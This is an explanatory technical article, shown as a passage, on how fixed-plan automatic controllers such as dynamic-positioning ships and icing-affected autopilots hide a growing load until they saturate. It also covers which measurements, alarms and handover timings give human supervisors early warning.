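# Alarms and human handover for autonomous controllers under wind, waves, ice and other environmental loads

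## What are the parts of a system in which a machine steers and a person stands by?

In automatic control, a machine holds a quantity such as speed, temperature or position at a chosen value without a person working the controls. Cruise control does this in cars, autopilots in aircraft, and regulators in chemical plants. In most of these systems, a person stands by for conditions that the machine cannot handle. An alarm alerts that person, who then has limited time to understand the situation and correct it.

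*Dynamic positioning* is a clear example of a system in which a machine steers and a person stands by. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Introduction to Dynamic Positioning (DP) Systems* (2019) describes it as a computer-controlled system that maintains a vessel's heading and position without mooring lines or anchors. It dates from the 1960s, and drilling, diving support and supply ships now depend on it when they have to stay in place next to something else.

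One example is a supply ship that lies thirty metres upwind of an oil platform and pumps fuel to it through a hose. Satellite receivers and a laser aimed at the platform measure the ship's position, a computer sets the thrusters (propellers that can push the hull sideways as well as forwards), and one operator sits at the console. The operator entered the position and heading to hold an hour ago and has touched nothing since. The ship has hardly moved, although the wind has been rising throughout that hour.

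The scene is invented but ordinary. The International Marine Contractors Association (IMCA), a trade body, publishes incident reports from ships of this kind. IMCA's *Push / force off* (2024) describes a vessel under fully automatic positioning in the North Sea. The crew had paused cargo work and been told to stand by for about an hour slightly upwind of a fixed platform, which the ship hit during the pause. Norway's regulator, the Petroleum Safety Authority, received reports of 16 loss-of-position incidents from 2014 to 2018, according to its *Report on safe termination of DP operations*. An accident rate can't be calculated from that total without the hours worked, but the regulator considers that such incidents could become major accidents.

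### The loop, the plan and the planner

The computer on the supply ship runs a *feedback loop*. It measures the ship's position and heading, compares them with the values the operator entered, orders thrust to correct any difference, and measures again. It controls only forward-and-back movement, side-to-side movement and rotation. Wind sensors let it counter a gust before the ship moves. Most other forces aren't measured directly, so the computer estimates them from the thrust needed to stay in place. Operators call all of this remaining force "current", whatever its source.

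A controller of this kind carries out a plan made by a planner, who decides where the ship should lie, which way it should face and when it should leave. On the supply ship, the master and the operator are the planners. A plan is *fixed* when the controller must follow it without changing it. Fjørtoft and Rødseth, in *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer*, make a similar distinction for ships that sail themselves. In autonomous execution, the ship follows a predefined program from its operator. In autonomous control, it may deviate from the plan within limits that the operator has allowed. If the wind rises, a ship under autonomous execution can only increase thrust, while one under autonomous control could also turn its bow to the weather or move away if its limits permit.

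Certification is one reason plans stay fixed. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations' shipping agency, says in its *Guidelines for Vessels and Units with Dynamic Positioning (DP) Systems* (2017) that nobody should make a significant change to a surveyed system without the flag state's approval. The U.S. Coast Guard wants owners to resubmit and test even software changes. Under these rules the operator can still type in a new position, but if the approved software cannot replan, nobody can add that ability in the middle of a job.

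The work can also keep a ship from leaving. A drilling ship has a pipe running to the seabed, and a diving ship may have people underneath it. In a case from IMCA (2024), a supply vessel was alongside a pipelaying vessel with a load on the crane hook when gusts of around 40 knots hit, and somebody had to unhook the load before the supply vessel could safely leave.

An uncrewed ship can lose its link to shore just when it needs a new instruction. Fjørtoft and Rødseth have the ship choose one of several prepared procedures in that case. Such a procedure is a *fallback*, an action the machine takes or a state it enters by itself. Often the system has no planner. An ordinary positioning computer, for example, has no component that assesses whether the ship should be there at all.

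What an alarm can achieve depends on the reason. A person who answers it can do the planning when the system has no planner, and can end a physical task if there is time, but cannot help a ship that is out of radio range.

### Load, margin and saturation

The wind, waves and current that push the supply ship off its spot are *disturbances*. O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Chapter 11. Common Feedback Architectures* uses the word for anything that tends to drive a system away from its desired operating point, so a disturbance need not be natural. In the pipelaying case, the larger ship ran its thrusters harder to hold against the gusts, and the wash from them pushed the supply ship away. A failed thruster on the supply ship made the problem worse.

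*Control authority* is the largest force or movement that the controller can command, here the most thrust that the ship can use against the weather. A single figure per ship is not enough, because a hull presents a narrow end and a long side to the sea and the thrusters do not push equally well in all directions. IMCA's *Vessel rotation leads to loss of position* (2019) describes a support vessel at a wind farm in a current of about 2.6 knots. The crew knew that this current exceeded the vessel's capability when it came from near the beam (the side). They judged that they could safely turn the vessel by joystick, away from the nearby mast, but it lost position.

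The *authority margin* is the control authority not yet in use. If wind and current take up 60 percent of the supply ship's sideways thrust, 40 percent remains. The offshore industry applies a stricter measure to ships with redundant equipment. Enough thrust must remain even after the worst single failure, which may take out several thrusters and generators together. A program called consequence analysis repeats this check throughout the work. IMO recommends that crews stop work when the ship would no longer pass, and that they allow for worsening weather and the time needed to stop.

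When the margin reaches zero, the thrusters are in *saturation*. The computer is already ordering all the available thrust, so the thrusters can't counter any further load. In this state "the control loop is therefore broken", as O'Reilly's textbook glossary, *Appendix A. Glossary*, puts it. The position on the screen can look normal until shortly before then, because the loop has been cancelling the load. How fast the position is lost afterwards depends on the wind and the thrust.

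*Safe Termination of DP Operations using Battery Hybrid DP Systems* (Town, Karlsen and Hogenboom, 2019) uses the term "force-off" for cases where the environment overpowers a system that has no fault. It distinguishes this from a drift-off, where a failure leaves too little thrust, and a drive-off, where a failure makes the thrusters push the ship out of position. In a force-off every component may be working to specification, so an alarm that responds only to broken parts will not sound as the ship leaves its station.

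### Alarm, handover and the time between

An *alarm* is a signal to the operator that something abnormal needs a timely response. Industrial standards add formal conditions. *Handover* is the transfer of control from the machine to the person. On the supply ship, it happens when the operator switches from automatic positioning to the joystick. The joystick works the same thrusters, so handover adds no force. The operator can, however, change the plan by stopping the pump, releasing the hose, turning the ship or leaving.

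That freedom is useful only if there is enough time to use it. Suppose the alarm sounds at 14:00 and the ship will strike the platform at 14:14 if nobody intervenes. Stopping the pump, releasing the hose and driving ahead until the ship is clear takes five minutes. The *point of no return*, the last moment at which some available action can still prevent the harm, is therefore 14:09. The *lead time*, from the alarm to the point of no return, is nine minutes. The *takeover time* runs from the alarm to the person's first adequate control action. An operator who looks up, works out what is happening and stops the pump at 14:03 has used three minutes and has six to spare. A quick-release coupling that saved two minutes would move the point of no return to 14:11 without any change to the alarm.

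Crews at sea can't tell from a clock when it will be too late to recover, so they set position limits in advance. IMCA's *Consequences of decisions* (2021) describes a drilling vessel connected by a pipe to a well in 2,000 metres of water. The crew used a yellow and a red circle around the intended position, and their operating guidelines called for disconnecting from the well at the red one. They began a 180-degree turn to bring the bow into a current of about 1.6 knots. The bow thrusters went to 100 percent, and 35 degrees into the turn the vessel was already close to the yellow circle. With the current pushing against its side, it was moving away at 0.7 knots and gaining speed. It then slowed, passed two metres beyond the red circle, and came back.

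The red circle was evidently a cautious estimate, since the vessel recovered from outside it. Still, the thrusters were at full power for part of that turn, and the crew depended on the current's force on the vessel weakening as the bow came round.

Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023), in *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS* (maritime autonomous surface ships), argue that a machine may steer without a watcher only while the shortest warning it can guarantee is longer than the longest time the operator needs to respond. Their example is a ship's autopilot. Somebody must watch it continuously among obstacles, but not when the way ahead is clear for long enough. If the crew connects a radar that alerts them early enough to any dangerous situation, they can stop watching again, even though the autopilot works exactly as before. On this view, an alarm can make up for the machine's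 lack of a planner, provided it comes early enough and the person called is able to change the course.

### Where the person is

How long a person needs to take over depends a good deal on what they were doing when the alarm sounded. The operator at the supply ship's console is a *continuous monitor*, who is already at the controls and has no other task. The U.S. Coast Guard expects such an operator to keep track of the weather, the ship's positioning capability, the power system and the thrusters. Fjørtoft and Rødseth suggest a response time of under 10 seconds for somebody who is already overseeing the operation. But Fiander (2024), in *Are DPOs overconfident in the technology?*, raises the concern that operators of very reliable positioning systems may be badly prepared for a major problem because they seldom meet one.

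A *standby* is a person who does other work or sleeps until an alarm sounds. MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) reports an agreement to study this arrangement for a very large ore carrier, whose crew would leave the bridge empty on open-ocean passages when defined conditions hold. The shipowner, Polaris Shipping, is to derive human response times from how real crews work. These would be useful because the existing figures are working assumptions, both from work that Rødseth co-wrote. Fjørtoft and Rødseth allow up to 10 minutes for an operator who is elsewhere and possibly asleep, while Rødseth and Wennersberg use 20 minutes as their example for a sleeping crew.

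The *remote supervisor* looks after several machines from a control room. An international safety code, not yet mandatory, has covered ships run this way since 1 July 2026, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human*. Krogness, in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*, describes a Norwegian design in which the screens ashore normally show only the most critical information about each ship. When a ship runs into difficulty, the system alerts the crew and rearranges the screens to show that ship in full. Rødseth and Wennersberg assume that each operator supervises at most six ships, with specialists available for harder cases.

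One crew can watch several ships as long as the ships get into trouble one at a time. Krogness describes a design that sensibly passes responsibility to another crew when several ships need help at once, but a storm can hit every ship in an area within the same hour, and the spare crews may be busy too.

### The chain from load to effective action

Wherever the person sits, a rescue by alarm runs through the same six links:

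1. The load grows.
2. The machine detects that it is running out of margin.
3. An alarm tells the person.
4. The person understands what is wrong.
5. The person acts.
6. The action works.

Town and colleagues describe a similar sequence for positioning ships, in which the operator detects the event, stops the activity safely, takes manual control and drives to a safe place. They note that later safeguards can depend on successful detection, and that stopping the activity safely may be extremely difficult in some situations. If each of the five links after the first held 95 times in 100, independently of the others, all five would hold about 77 times in 100. Assuming independence is optimistic, since the weather that loads the thrusters also sets off many warnings at the console and makes the escape harder.

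Incidents at sea show that these systems can fail at different points. In some cases behind IMCA's *DP Consequence Analysis* (2022), detection came too late, and a train of large waves pushed the ship off position before the consequence analysis raised its alarm. The ship in IMCA's *There* was working in an average wind of about 28 knots and a swell of 3.2 metres, and had been slipping three to five metres out of position quite often. Its officers accepted this because they were on the sheltered side of the installation, where a drifting ship moves away from it. When the out-of-limit warnings came, followed within seconds by alarms for each position reference, the operator did not fully take them in, and the ship began to drift aft and lose its heading.

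On the supply vessel beside the pipelayer, the crew got as far as the last step in the response. The master immediately alerted the pipelayer's bridge, but there was no time left to unhook the load, and a container went from the supply vessel's deck into the sea as the vessel lost position.

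## How does a controller with a fixed plan fail as the load on it grows?

A controller that is not allowed to change its plan can respond to a growing disturbance only by pushing back harder. At first it compensates fully, with hardly any visible error. Its margin then shrinks until it saturates, and departure follows. The margin can take ten minutes or a whole afternoon to run out, but the departure may take only two minutes.

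### A ship in a rising wind

A hypothetical ship of 5,000 tonnes illustrates the timing. The wind blows on its side with a force, in newtons, of 500 times the square of the wind speed in metres per second. Its thrusters can resist up to 200 kilonewtons (kN), so they saturate when the wind reaches 20 m/s, a gale (500 × 20² = 200,000 newtons). The wind starts at 10 m/s and rises by 1 m/s every minute.

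| Minute | Wind (m/s) | Wind force (kN) | Thrust in use | Distance off position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | 25% | under half a metre |
| 5 | 15 | 113 | 56% | under half a metre |
| 8 | 18 | 162 | 81% | under half a metre |
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 100% | under half a metre |
| 11 | 21 | 221 | 100% | about 2.5 m |
| 12 | 22 | 242 | 100% | about 20 m |

Each further metre per second of wind requires more thrust than the one before. Going from 10 to 11 m/s takes about 5 percent of the ship's thrust, and going from 19 to 20 takes nearly 10. An operator who checked at minute five would find a comfortable-sounding 44 percent of the thrust in reserve, but the rising wind uses all of it in the next five minutes.

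The drift after saturation follows from Newton's second law. Just above 20 m/s, the wind force grows by about 333 newtons every second, and the thrusters can't match any of that growth. After *t* seconds the unopposed force is therefore 333*t* newtons. Dividing by the ship's mass gives its acceleration, and integrating twice gives the distance:

distance = 333 × *t*³ / (6 × 5,000,000) metres

The ship is 5 m off position after about 77 seconds and 20 m off after about two minutes. The distance grows with the cube of the time, so after half a minute the ship has moved only 30 cm. The calculation ignores water drag, which would slow a real ship more as it gathered speed, so these times tend to be too short. But if a gust raised the wind straight from 20 to 22 m/s, the ship would be 5 m off in about 35 seconds.

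A sudden load can also black out a vessel that seems to have ample spare power. IMCA's *DP Event Bulletin 03-24* (2024) describes a drilling rig in 43 knots of wind with its four running generators at about 45 percent load. During a ten-degree change of heading, a large wave hit the rig and power demand spiked. All four generators raised fault alarms. The power management system started and connected a standby generator, then disconnected the original four. The standby generator ramped up to 100 percent and tripped, and the rig blacked out. Power came back within 12 seconds, after the rig had shifted 7 m.

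Weather alone does not often overpower a healthy ship, according to the same bulletin. Of the 138 positioning events that IMCA had received for 2024 by that September, one had the environment as its main cause and two had "external factors", compared with 54 for thrusters and propulsion and 38 for power. Equipment failures and weather are hard to separate, though, because a failure lowers the load at which the ship saturates. If the invented ship lost a quarter of its thrust, it would saturate at 17.3 m/s, almost three minutes sooner.

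### Integral action and windup

The position error stays small before saturation because of how most controllers calculate thrust. The simplest method is *proportional* control, in which thrust depends only on the present error. Suppose the invented ship's computer ordered 50 kN for every metre off position. The ship would have to sit 1 m downwind of its mark to hold against 50 kN of wind, and 4 m downwind to hold against 200 kN. It would keep station poorly, but anyone watching its position could work out the load.

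Engineers remove this offset with *integral action*. The controller also adds up the error over time and adds thrust in proportion to the running total, so the thrust keeps growing until the error is gone. In a steady wind, the ship ends up exactly on its mark, whether it is using 25 or 95 percent of its thrust.

A load that keeps rising leaves a small position error, equal to the rate at which the load grows divided by the integral gain (the setting that converts accumulated error into thrust). If the gain on the invented ship adds 1 kN of thrust per second for each metre of error, the error is about 17 cm at 10 m/s of wind and 33 cm at 20 m/s. Between those wind speeds the thrust quadruples but the ship moves only 16 cm, which its ordinary motion in waves would easily hide. A wind sensor that lets the computer adjust the thrust in advance would make the error smaller still.

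Once the thrusters saturate, the error no longer goes away, so the running total keeps growing and the computer orders more thrust than they can give. This is *integrator windup*. By the time the invented ship is 20 m off position, the integral part of its order has reached about 800 kN, four times the thrusters' limit. If the wind then dropped, the thrusters would stay at full power for too long, because the total can only come down while the ship is on the other side of its mark. The ship would overshoot into the wind, which is towards the platform if it is working on the platform's downwind side.

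The usual remedy, *anti-windup*, stops the accumulated error from growing while the thrusters are at their limit. It makes the return to position more orderly but adds no force, so it can't prevent the vessel from being pushed off position.

Something similar happened, without full saturation, in river trials of a small uncrewed boat. In *Dynamic Autonomous Surface Vehicle Controls Under Changing Environmental Forces*, Moulton, Karapetyan and colleagues (2019) ran a motorised kayak along straight lines with a standard controller that combined proportional, integral and damping terms. Going with the current, the boat strayed up to 9.32 m from its line and swung back and forth across it, which they attributed to accumulated error in the controller. Going against the current, it strayed no more than 3.86 m. Retuning the integral term could help downstream but made the boat oscillate upstream.

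The average current was under 0.7 m/s and the boat could do more than 6 m/s, so it had ample speed to counter the current. The controller was badly matched to the conditions. When the team measured wind and current and shifted the boat's waypoints in advance to compensate, the worst downstream error fell to 1.48 m with the same engine. The current was still there, but better compensation made it much harder to see in the boat's track.

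### What the loop hides from the watcher

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), writing mainly about process plants in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by working against the changes it causes, so that "trends do not become apparent until they are beyond control". She concluded that the automatic equipment should itself watch for unusual movements of the variables. She also argued that automatic systems should fail obviously instead of degrading gracefully as people do, because a gradual decline is hard to notice.

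Aircraft icing provides well-documented examples. Ice adds drag and disrupts the airflow over the wing. To hold its altitude, the aircraft has to raise its nose, and it slows down unless someone adds power. If it gets too slow, the wing stalls, which means the airflow separates from it and much of the lift disappears.

On 19 March 2001, a Comair EMB-120, a twin-propeller airliner with 28 people aboard, was cruising from Nassau to Orlando at 17,000 feet with its autopilot holding the altitude. According to the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Accident Final Report* (2022), which reconstructed the flight from its data recorder, the speed fell from 183 knots to about 137 in three minutes. Over the same period, the altitude stayed constant while the autopilot moved the pitch trim, a setting that holds the nose up or down, from about 0 to about 7 degrees nose-up.

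Then the autopilot disengaged, the nose dropped and the aircraft rolled about 80 degrees to the left. It rolled several more times, once completely, before the pilots regained control at about 10,000 feet. The tail had substantial damage, but nobody was hurt.

To keep track of the autopilot, the captain routinely rested his leg against the trim wheel to feel it turn, a common technique among the airline's pilots on this type. The wheel must have turned about 1.3 times in those three minutes, but he did not feel it. The engines were at only about 55 percent torque when the autopilot disconnected, so more power was available to restore the aircraft's speed. The autopilot was controlling altitude by raising the nose, and the crew did not add power in time. The NTSB gave the crew's failure to maintain airspeed as the probable cause.

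It is less clear how control passed to the pilots. The NTSB wrote that the aircraft rolled after the autopilot "was disengaged", but did not say who disengaged it. The pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association, told investigators that the crew disconnected the autopilot after the aircraft had departed controlled flight. Either way, the pilots received an aircraft that was stalling or about to stall.

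A similar upset happened on 2 January 2006 to an American Eagle Saab 340 climbing out of San Luis Obispo, California. This time the autopilot was holding a rate of climb. The NTSB's *Aviation Incident Final Report* (2022) gives the speed as 180 knots about two minutes before the upset, 144 knots at 26 seconds before it and 130 knots when control was lost. The speed fell fastest in the last ten seconds. The aircraft rolled 86 degrees one way and 140 the other, and fell from 11,700 feet to about 6,500 before the crew recovered it, again with no injuries.

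In its *Safety Recommendation* (2006), a letter to the aviation regulator, the NTSB calculated that the aircraft reached the stall warning's trigger point three seconds after it had begun to roll. A more sensitive version of the warning, fitted to Saab 340s in Canada, would have sounded one second before the roll began. At 144 knots, the aircraft also began to roll slightly against its ailerons, the wing surfaces that control roll, but the autopilot masked this symptom by correcting it. The NTSB reads this slight roll as a sign that the airflow was already separating, at a speed still above the airline's 141-knot minimum for icing.

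Ice had therefore moved the limit as well as using up the margin. The Comair aircraft's manual gave a stall speed of about 115 knots at its weight, but the aircraft went out of control at around 140. A pilot who compared the airspeed with the manual would have overestimated the margin by about 25 knots. As little as a quarter of an inch of ice on the front of the wing can raise the stall speed by 25 to 40 knots, according to the NTSB safety alert *Flying in Icing Conditions*. The invented ship is an easier case in this respect, because its thrusters don't weaken as the wind rises.

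The danger depended heavily on which quantity the autopilot was set to hold. American Eagle's manual allowed climbs in ice only in the mode that holds airspeed. In that mode, the growing load would have slowed the climb, which is much less dangerous than losing airspeed. The first officer had selected the mode that holds climb rate, so the airspeed fell instead. A fixed plan maintains one quantity at the expense of others, so someone who monitors only that quantity will not see the problem.

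The NTSB thinks the autopilots contributed to the surprise. It judged that the Saab's slow pitch-up was probably too gentle for the crew to feel, and that a pilot flying by hand would have had to keep pulling or trimming and would more likely have noticed. It listed other upsets with the autopilot on, including three Saab 340 incidents in Australia. In one of those, in 2002, the speed fell 20 knots in the last eight seconds and the aircraft descended to 112 feet above the ground. But this list can't show how much the autopilot adds to the risk, because nobody has compared it with the flights through icing conditions on which the autopilot was on and nothing happened.

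The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *Embraer EMB-120RT* describes a 1997 crash near Monroe, Michigan, in which a Comair aircraft went out of control in ice after its autopilot disconnected automatically, killing all 29 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) then asked for a rule that pilots of such aircraft fly by hand once they switch on the anti-ice systems. The FAA at first disagreed, and in January 2001, nine weeks before the upset on the flight from Nassau, the NTSB judged its response unacceptable and closed the request. The airlines reasonably objected that an autopilot relieves the crew when they are busiest. In 2006 the NTSB asked again, this time with an exception for short periods of high workload.

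In a simulator experiment, Van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues (2025, *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*) had 20 licensed pilots fly a light twin-engine aircraft with and without the autopilot. They told the pilots that the purpose was to judge the simulator's realism. In the icing scenario, the aircraft slowly tended to pitch up, and the autopilot countered this by moving the control column forward, which the pilots could see and feel. After 92 seconds the column reached its forward limit, and without other action the aircraft would stall.

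With the autopilot on, eight of the 20 pilots noticed the ice only as the stall began, compared with two of 20 when they flew by hand. Average detection times were 78 seconds with the autopilot and 70 by hand, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058). The difference was larger between pilots who held the column during automatic flight and those who did not. Those who held it detected the ice 23 seconds earlier on average, and six of the seven who did not hold it noticed the ice only at the stall.

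Two further results from the experiment qualify Bainbridge's point. When an engine slowly lost power, the pilots were equally quick with and without the autopilot, at about 20 seconds, and most of those on autopilot noticed a falling pressure reading on the engine display. A trend is hidden only if no instrument that people look at shows it. The two pilots who were late when flying by hand seem to have been correcting the problem without being aware of it, so people who compensate well can also hide a trend from themselves.

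### Decompensation

The systems engineer David Woods has described the same pattern in machines, hospitals and other organisations. Woods (2018), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, uses the word *decompensation* for a breakdown in which a system exhausts its capacity to respond while disturbances keep coming. Automatic responses make up for a growing disturbance at first, but they can't do so indefinitely, and the system eventually collapses. Doctors use the term similarly for a patient whose heart has compensated for a disease for years and then abruptly fails.

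Woods measures the danger by comparing the remaining capacity with the coming demands, which is stricter than looking at the margin alone. The invented ship has 44 percent of its thrust left at minute five. If the forecast is for 25 m/s, it will need 313 kN and can produce only 200 kN, so by this measure it is already in danger.

Woods calls a system *brittle* when its performance drops rapidly once events push it past its boundary. The desirable opposite is *graceful extensibility*, the ability to stretch further by drawing on new resources and ways of working. Despite the similar name, this is reasonably compatible with Bainbridge's warning against graceful degradation, since she objected to a decline that nobody can see and Woods wants something extra to be available when the ordinary response runs out. A controller with a fixed plan has no such reserve, so anything extra has to come from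 outside it.

Woods also thinks that people are generally overconfident about where the boundary lies. Woods and Cook argue in *Incidents* that disruptions provide information about the boundary because they show how a system behaves near its limits. A crew learns little about how their ship will behave in a gale from watching it hold position through a mild season.

### What robust control guarantees

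Engineers can sometimes prove in advance that a controller will keep the error within a known limit. In *robust control*, the designer states a bound on the disturbance, such as "no more than 150 kN", and designs a controller that stays within the error limit for every disturbance inside that bound. For the invented ship, such a proof is possible for a wind force of 150 kN but not for a sustained 220 kN, whatever the software, because the thrusters can produce at most 200 kN.

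The proof no longer applies outside the bound. The error might stay small for a while if the controller still has some control authority left, or it might grow without limit, and the guarantee can't be used to predict which.

Software that relies on assumptions about the disturbance can also make matters worse when those assumptions fail. The supply ship whose officers had accepted frequent slips of three to five metres had two satellite receivers, a radar and a laser to fix its position. Its computer rejected any sensor whose reading differed from the predicted position by more than 5 m. This is a sensible way to catch a faulty sensor if the ship can't move that suddenly. According to IMCA's bulletin, a train of waves then moved the ship faster than the prediction allowed, and the computer rejected all four sensors. That left it with only an estimated position while the ship drifted. The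 manufacturer had updated software that handled such waves better.

### A controller that can replan

A controller that may change its plan can also move to reduce the load. If the invented ship met only a quarter as much wind force with its bow to the wind, turning that way would cut its thrust use in a 20 m/s wind from 100 to 25 percent. This assumes that its thrusters push as hard lengthwise as sideways.

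Replanning can help even when the disturbance is too strong for any guarantee. *Stranding Risk for Underactuated Vessels in Complex Ocean Currents* (Doering, Wiggert and colleagues, 2023) simulates drifting vessels that can propel themselves at only 0.1 m/s. Currents reached 1.4 m/s, and forecasts were typically wrong by about 0.2 m/s. Robust control requires a region that the vessel can always stay inside, whatever the current does within the bound on forecast error. No such region exists here, because the forecast error is twice the speed at which the vessel can propel itself.

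The controller recalculates a map of the whole journey every day, when a new forecast arrives, and reads the best direction from it about every ten minutes. The map leaves out places from which the current would inevitably carry the vessel into shallow water, so the controller tries to stay clear of them. Propulsion of 0.1 m/s is weak compared with the current, but over a day it moves the vessel more than 8 km, which can be enough to put it into a different current.

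Doering and colleagues simulated 1,146 missions close to obstacles off California, Mexico and Hawaii, counting any vessel that entered water shallower than 150 m as stranded. Their controller, which replanned and took account of the shallows, stranded 11 vessels, or 0.96 percent. Vessels that simply drifted stranded in 4.89 percent of missions, and those with a controller that replanned but ignored the shallows stranded in 4.71 percent. Both controllers reached the target in roughly 37 percent of missions.

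The team also tried designing for disturbances of up to 0.1 m/s, a limit the vessel could match but that was unrealistically low. That version stranded twice as often as the one without a limit and reached its target less often. A limit chosen because the mathematics can handle it gives poor protection if disturbances at sea exceed it.

These results are good evidence for replanning on a map that includes the hazards, but weaker evidence against fixed plans, because none of the controllers followed a fixed route. The drifting vessels are the closest case to having no planner, but they also had no propulsion.

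Simulations of one drone docking with another in mid-air show that replanning also has limits. In *Nonlinear Model Predictive Control via Sequential Convex Programming for Drone-to-Drone Docking*, Balachandar, Hari and Unni (2026) used a planner that continually recalculates the approach, looking 2.5 seconds ahead. The approaching drone must stay within a cone around the docking port. The researchers increased the strength of the random wind, expressed as a standard deviation, and ran ten trials at each level.

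| | Wind level 0.1 | Wind level 0.3 | Wind level 0.5 | Wind level 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docking time (s) | 5.68 | 5.98 | 6.70 | over 15 (failed) |
| Control effort | 1.24 | 1.39 | 1.65 | 2.87 |
| Largest departure from the cone | 0.0° | 0.2° | 0.7° | 5.8° |

Docking time rose by 18 percent and control effort by 33 percent between the lowest wind level and 0.5. At 1.0 the drone no longer docked, and Balachandar and colleagues estimate that the task becomes infeasible at about 0.8. It is hard to tell from so few wind levels how abruptly the controller fails, but before the failure control effort grew proportionally more than docking time, much as the ship's thrust rises before its position changes.

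The planner could choose any path but had to dock. The wind kept moving the target, and no path solved the problem of staying lined up with it. Being able to change the route is of limited use if the task is fixed. A planner allowed to wait for calmer air or give up might have avoided the failure.

Changing the plan also uses up control authority while the change is under way. The drilling vessel that drifted two metres beyond its red circle had to take the current broadside before its bow could face it. The crew had started an extra engine before the turn, and during it they adjusted the controller to prioritise heading. They did not see the vessel slow down until it was about 35 m from its intended position.

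The vessel took 20 minutes to settle on its new heading. IMCA, which published the case as "Heading change left too late", found that the thrusters did not have enough power for the conditions. It was unclear from the incident report why the crew turned when they did. IMCA's reviewers thought that the crew should have expected to lose position and should have seriously considered securing the work on the well before turning.

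## Which measurements show early that a controller is near its limit?

If the crew of the invented ship watched only its position as the wind rose, they would see nothing wrong until the thrusters reached their limit. Thrust gives an earlier warning because it climbs from the first minute, and the computer can use it to work out how hard the weather is pushing the ship. A forecast may show the gale hours before it arrives. Earlier warnings usually depend on more assumptions about the ship and the weather, so they can be wrong in more ways.

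### Deviation from the plan

The deviation is the distance between the measured position and the one the operator entered. It is easy to compute and needs no model of the weather. The Marine Technology Society's *DP Operations Guidance* (2012), written for crews of construction ships, gives example limits of 3 m off position for a warning and 5 m for stopping work. The invented ship passes 3 m about 65 seconds after its thrusters saturate, and 5 m about 12 seconds later. A much tighter limit would hardly help, since ordinary wave motion would keep triggering it.

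The measured deviation is also unreliable when the position sensors are wrong. IMCA's *DP Event Bulletin 02/23* (2023) describes a diving vessel with two satellite receivers and two acoustic sensors, which the computer weighted equally. The acoustic readings became wrong and diverged from the satellite readings. Over forty minutes the crew switched sensors off and recalibrated them several times, and the vessel ended up 37 m from its intended position. Recalibrating a sensor erases the earlier track from the position plot and gives the computer a new point of origin, so the ship's earlier movement no longer shows as a deviation.

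### Control effort and the authority margin

The simplest early sign is how much of the available control force the controller is using. For thrusters, the computer divides the thrust in use by the maximum available thrust, and the unused fraction is the authority margin. On the Comair flight, the equivalent sign was the steadily moving pitch trim. In the Marine Technology Society's example table, the crew reassess the risk when any thruster approaches 50 percent load and halt the work above 50 percent. The table also lists an "inexplicable ramp up of thrusters" as a reason to reassess at any load.

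The percentage on the display may refer to a thruster's rotational speed, power or thrust. When a ship is hardly moving, a propeller's thrust grows roughly with the square of its rotational speed, and its power with the cube. A reading of 50 percent means about 25 percent of the available thrust if it refers to speed, and about 63 percent if it refers to power.

A worked example in the same guidance shows how much it can matter whether thruster readings measure power or thrust. In a wind of 45 to 50 knots and 6 m waves, a ship with eight thrusters running at 43 to 50 percent stays within 2 m of its mark. In the same weather with four thrusters off, the other four run at 100 percent and the ship can't hold position. If the readings were of power, the eight thrusters were already giving about 60 percent of their full thrust, and four would have needed 120 percent. If the readings were of thrust,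 four would have needed only about 93 percent each and should just have managed.

In the opinion piece *DP Consequence Analysis Should Become Less Useless*, Kerr (2024), a practitioner, points out that thrusters take time to turn and speed up after a failure. Meanwhile the ship starts to move, and stopping it takes more force than holding it still did. Kerr thinks that even 40 percent thrust is too much for most ships that could lose half their thrusters at once, and that some should stay at 30 percent.

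Control effort gives little warning of a sudden load. The generators on the drilling rig that blacked out were at about 45 percent when a large wave hit it. Control effort doesn't show that the limit itself has moved, as when ice raised the stall speed of the Comair aircraft. It can also cause false alarms, because any ordinary change of heading temporarily raises it.

### Consequence analysis

On ships with redundant equipment, the margin must also cover the worst single failure. Owners identify this *worst-case failure* by analysing how each component can fail. For a supply ship in IMCA's *Case Study*, the design allowed for the loss of one switchboard, which would also disable two thrusters and two generators. On ships of the highest equipment class, the analysis must also cover a fire or flood that disables everything in one compartment.

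*Consequence analysis* starts from the average thrust and power in use. The program leaves out the equipment that the worst-case failure would disable and checks whether the rest could still produce the same total force and turning moment. If not, many systems start a timer and sound an alarm only if the shortfall lasts. According to IMCA, the classification society DNV recommends three periods of one minute.

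Suppose the worst failure would remove half of the invented ship's thrust. The remaining 100 kN could hold it in winds of up to 14.1 m/s, and the wind reaches that speed after 4 minutes and 8 seconds. With a three-minute timer, the alarm sounds at 7 minutes and 8 seconds. The intact ship saturates at ten minutes, so the timer cuts the warning time by about half. An operator who saw the thrust pass 50 percent would have had the same information three minutes before the alarm.

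IMCA calls these programs "typically non-conservative" because the ship may already be in difficulty when the alarm sounds, usually with no earlier warning. Kerr complains of alarms that arrive 5 to 15 minutes after the ship has lost its redundancy. That is one person's experience, but the averaging and the timer both tend to delay the alarm.

The calculation also ignores the transition after a failure. Some ships are now allowed to count standby generators in the analysis, which lets them run fewer engines. Bø simulated how such a ship recovers in the minutes when its standby generators are still starting. The static calculation was sometimes too optimistic, because a ship that would have enough thrust after recovery may lose position before then.

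The program may also be testing for the wrong failure. The Marine Technology Society tells operators to find out which failure the program tests for, and not to assume that it is the worst case.

According to IMCA, even an intermittent consequence analysis alarm means that the ship is outside the limits within which it could survive its worst failure. IMCA's drill sheet *Consequence analysis Class DP2 & DP3* has crews discuss whether an operator should be "ignoring and cancelling" the alarm, which suggests that some operators do this.

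Reserve capacity is still worth having. In another case from the 2023 IMCA bulletin, a supply ship was working beside a fixed installation with one generator connected and a battery supporting it. A fault in the battery system cut power to two of the ship's five thrusters. Three standby generators started automatically, and the ship held position. IMCA notes that the ship had stayed within the weather limits for its worst-case failure, and advises crews not to wait for the consequence analysis alarm.

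### Estimating the disturbance itself

Thrust shows the load only indirectly, since a ship that is changing position also uses thrust to speed up and slow down. A *disturbance observer* separates the two. It is a program that calculates the unmeasured force from the way the ship moves:

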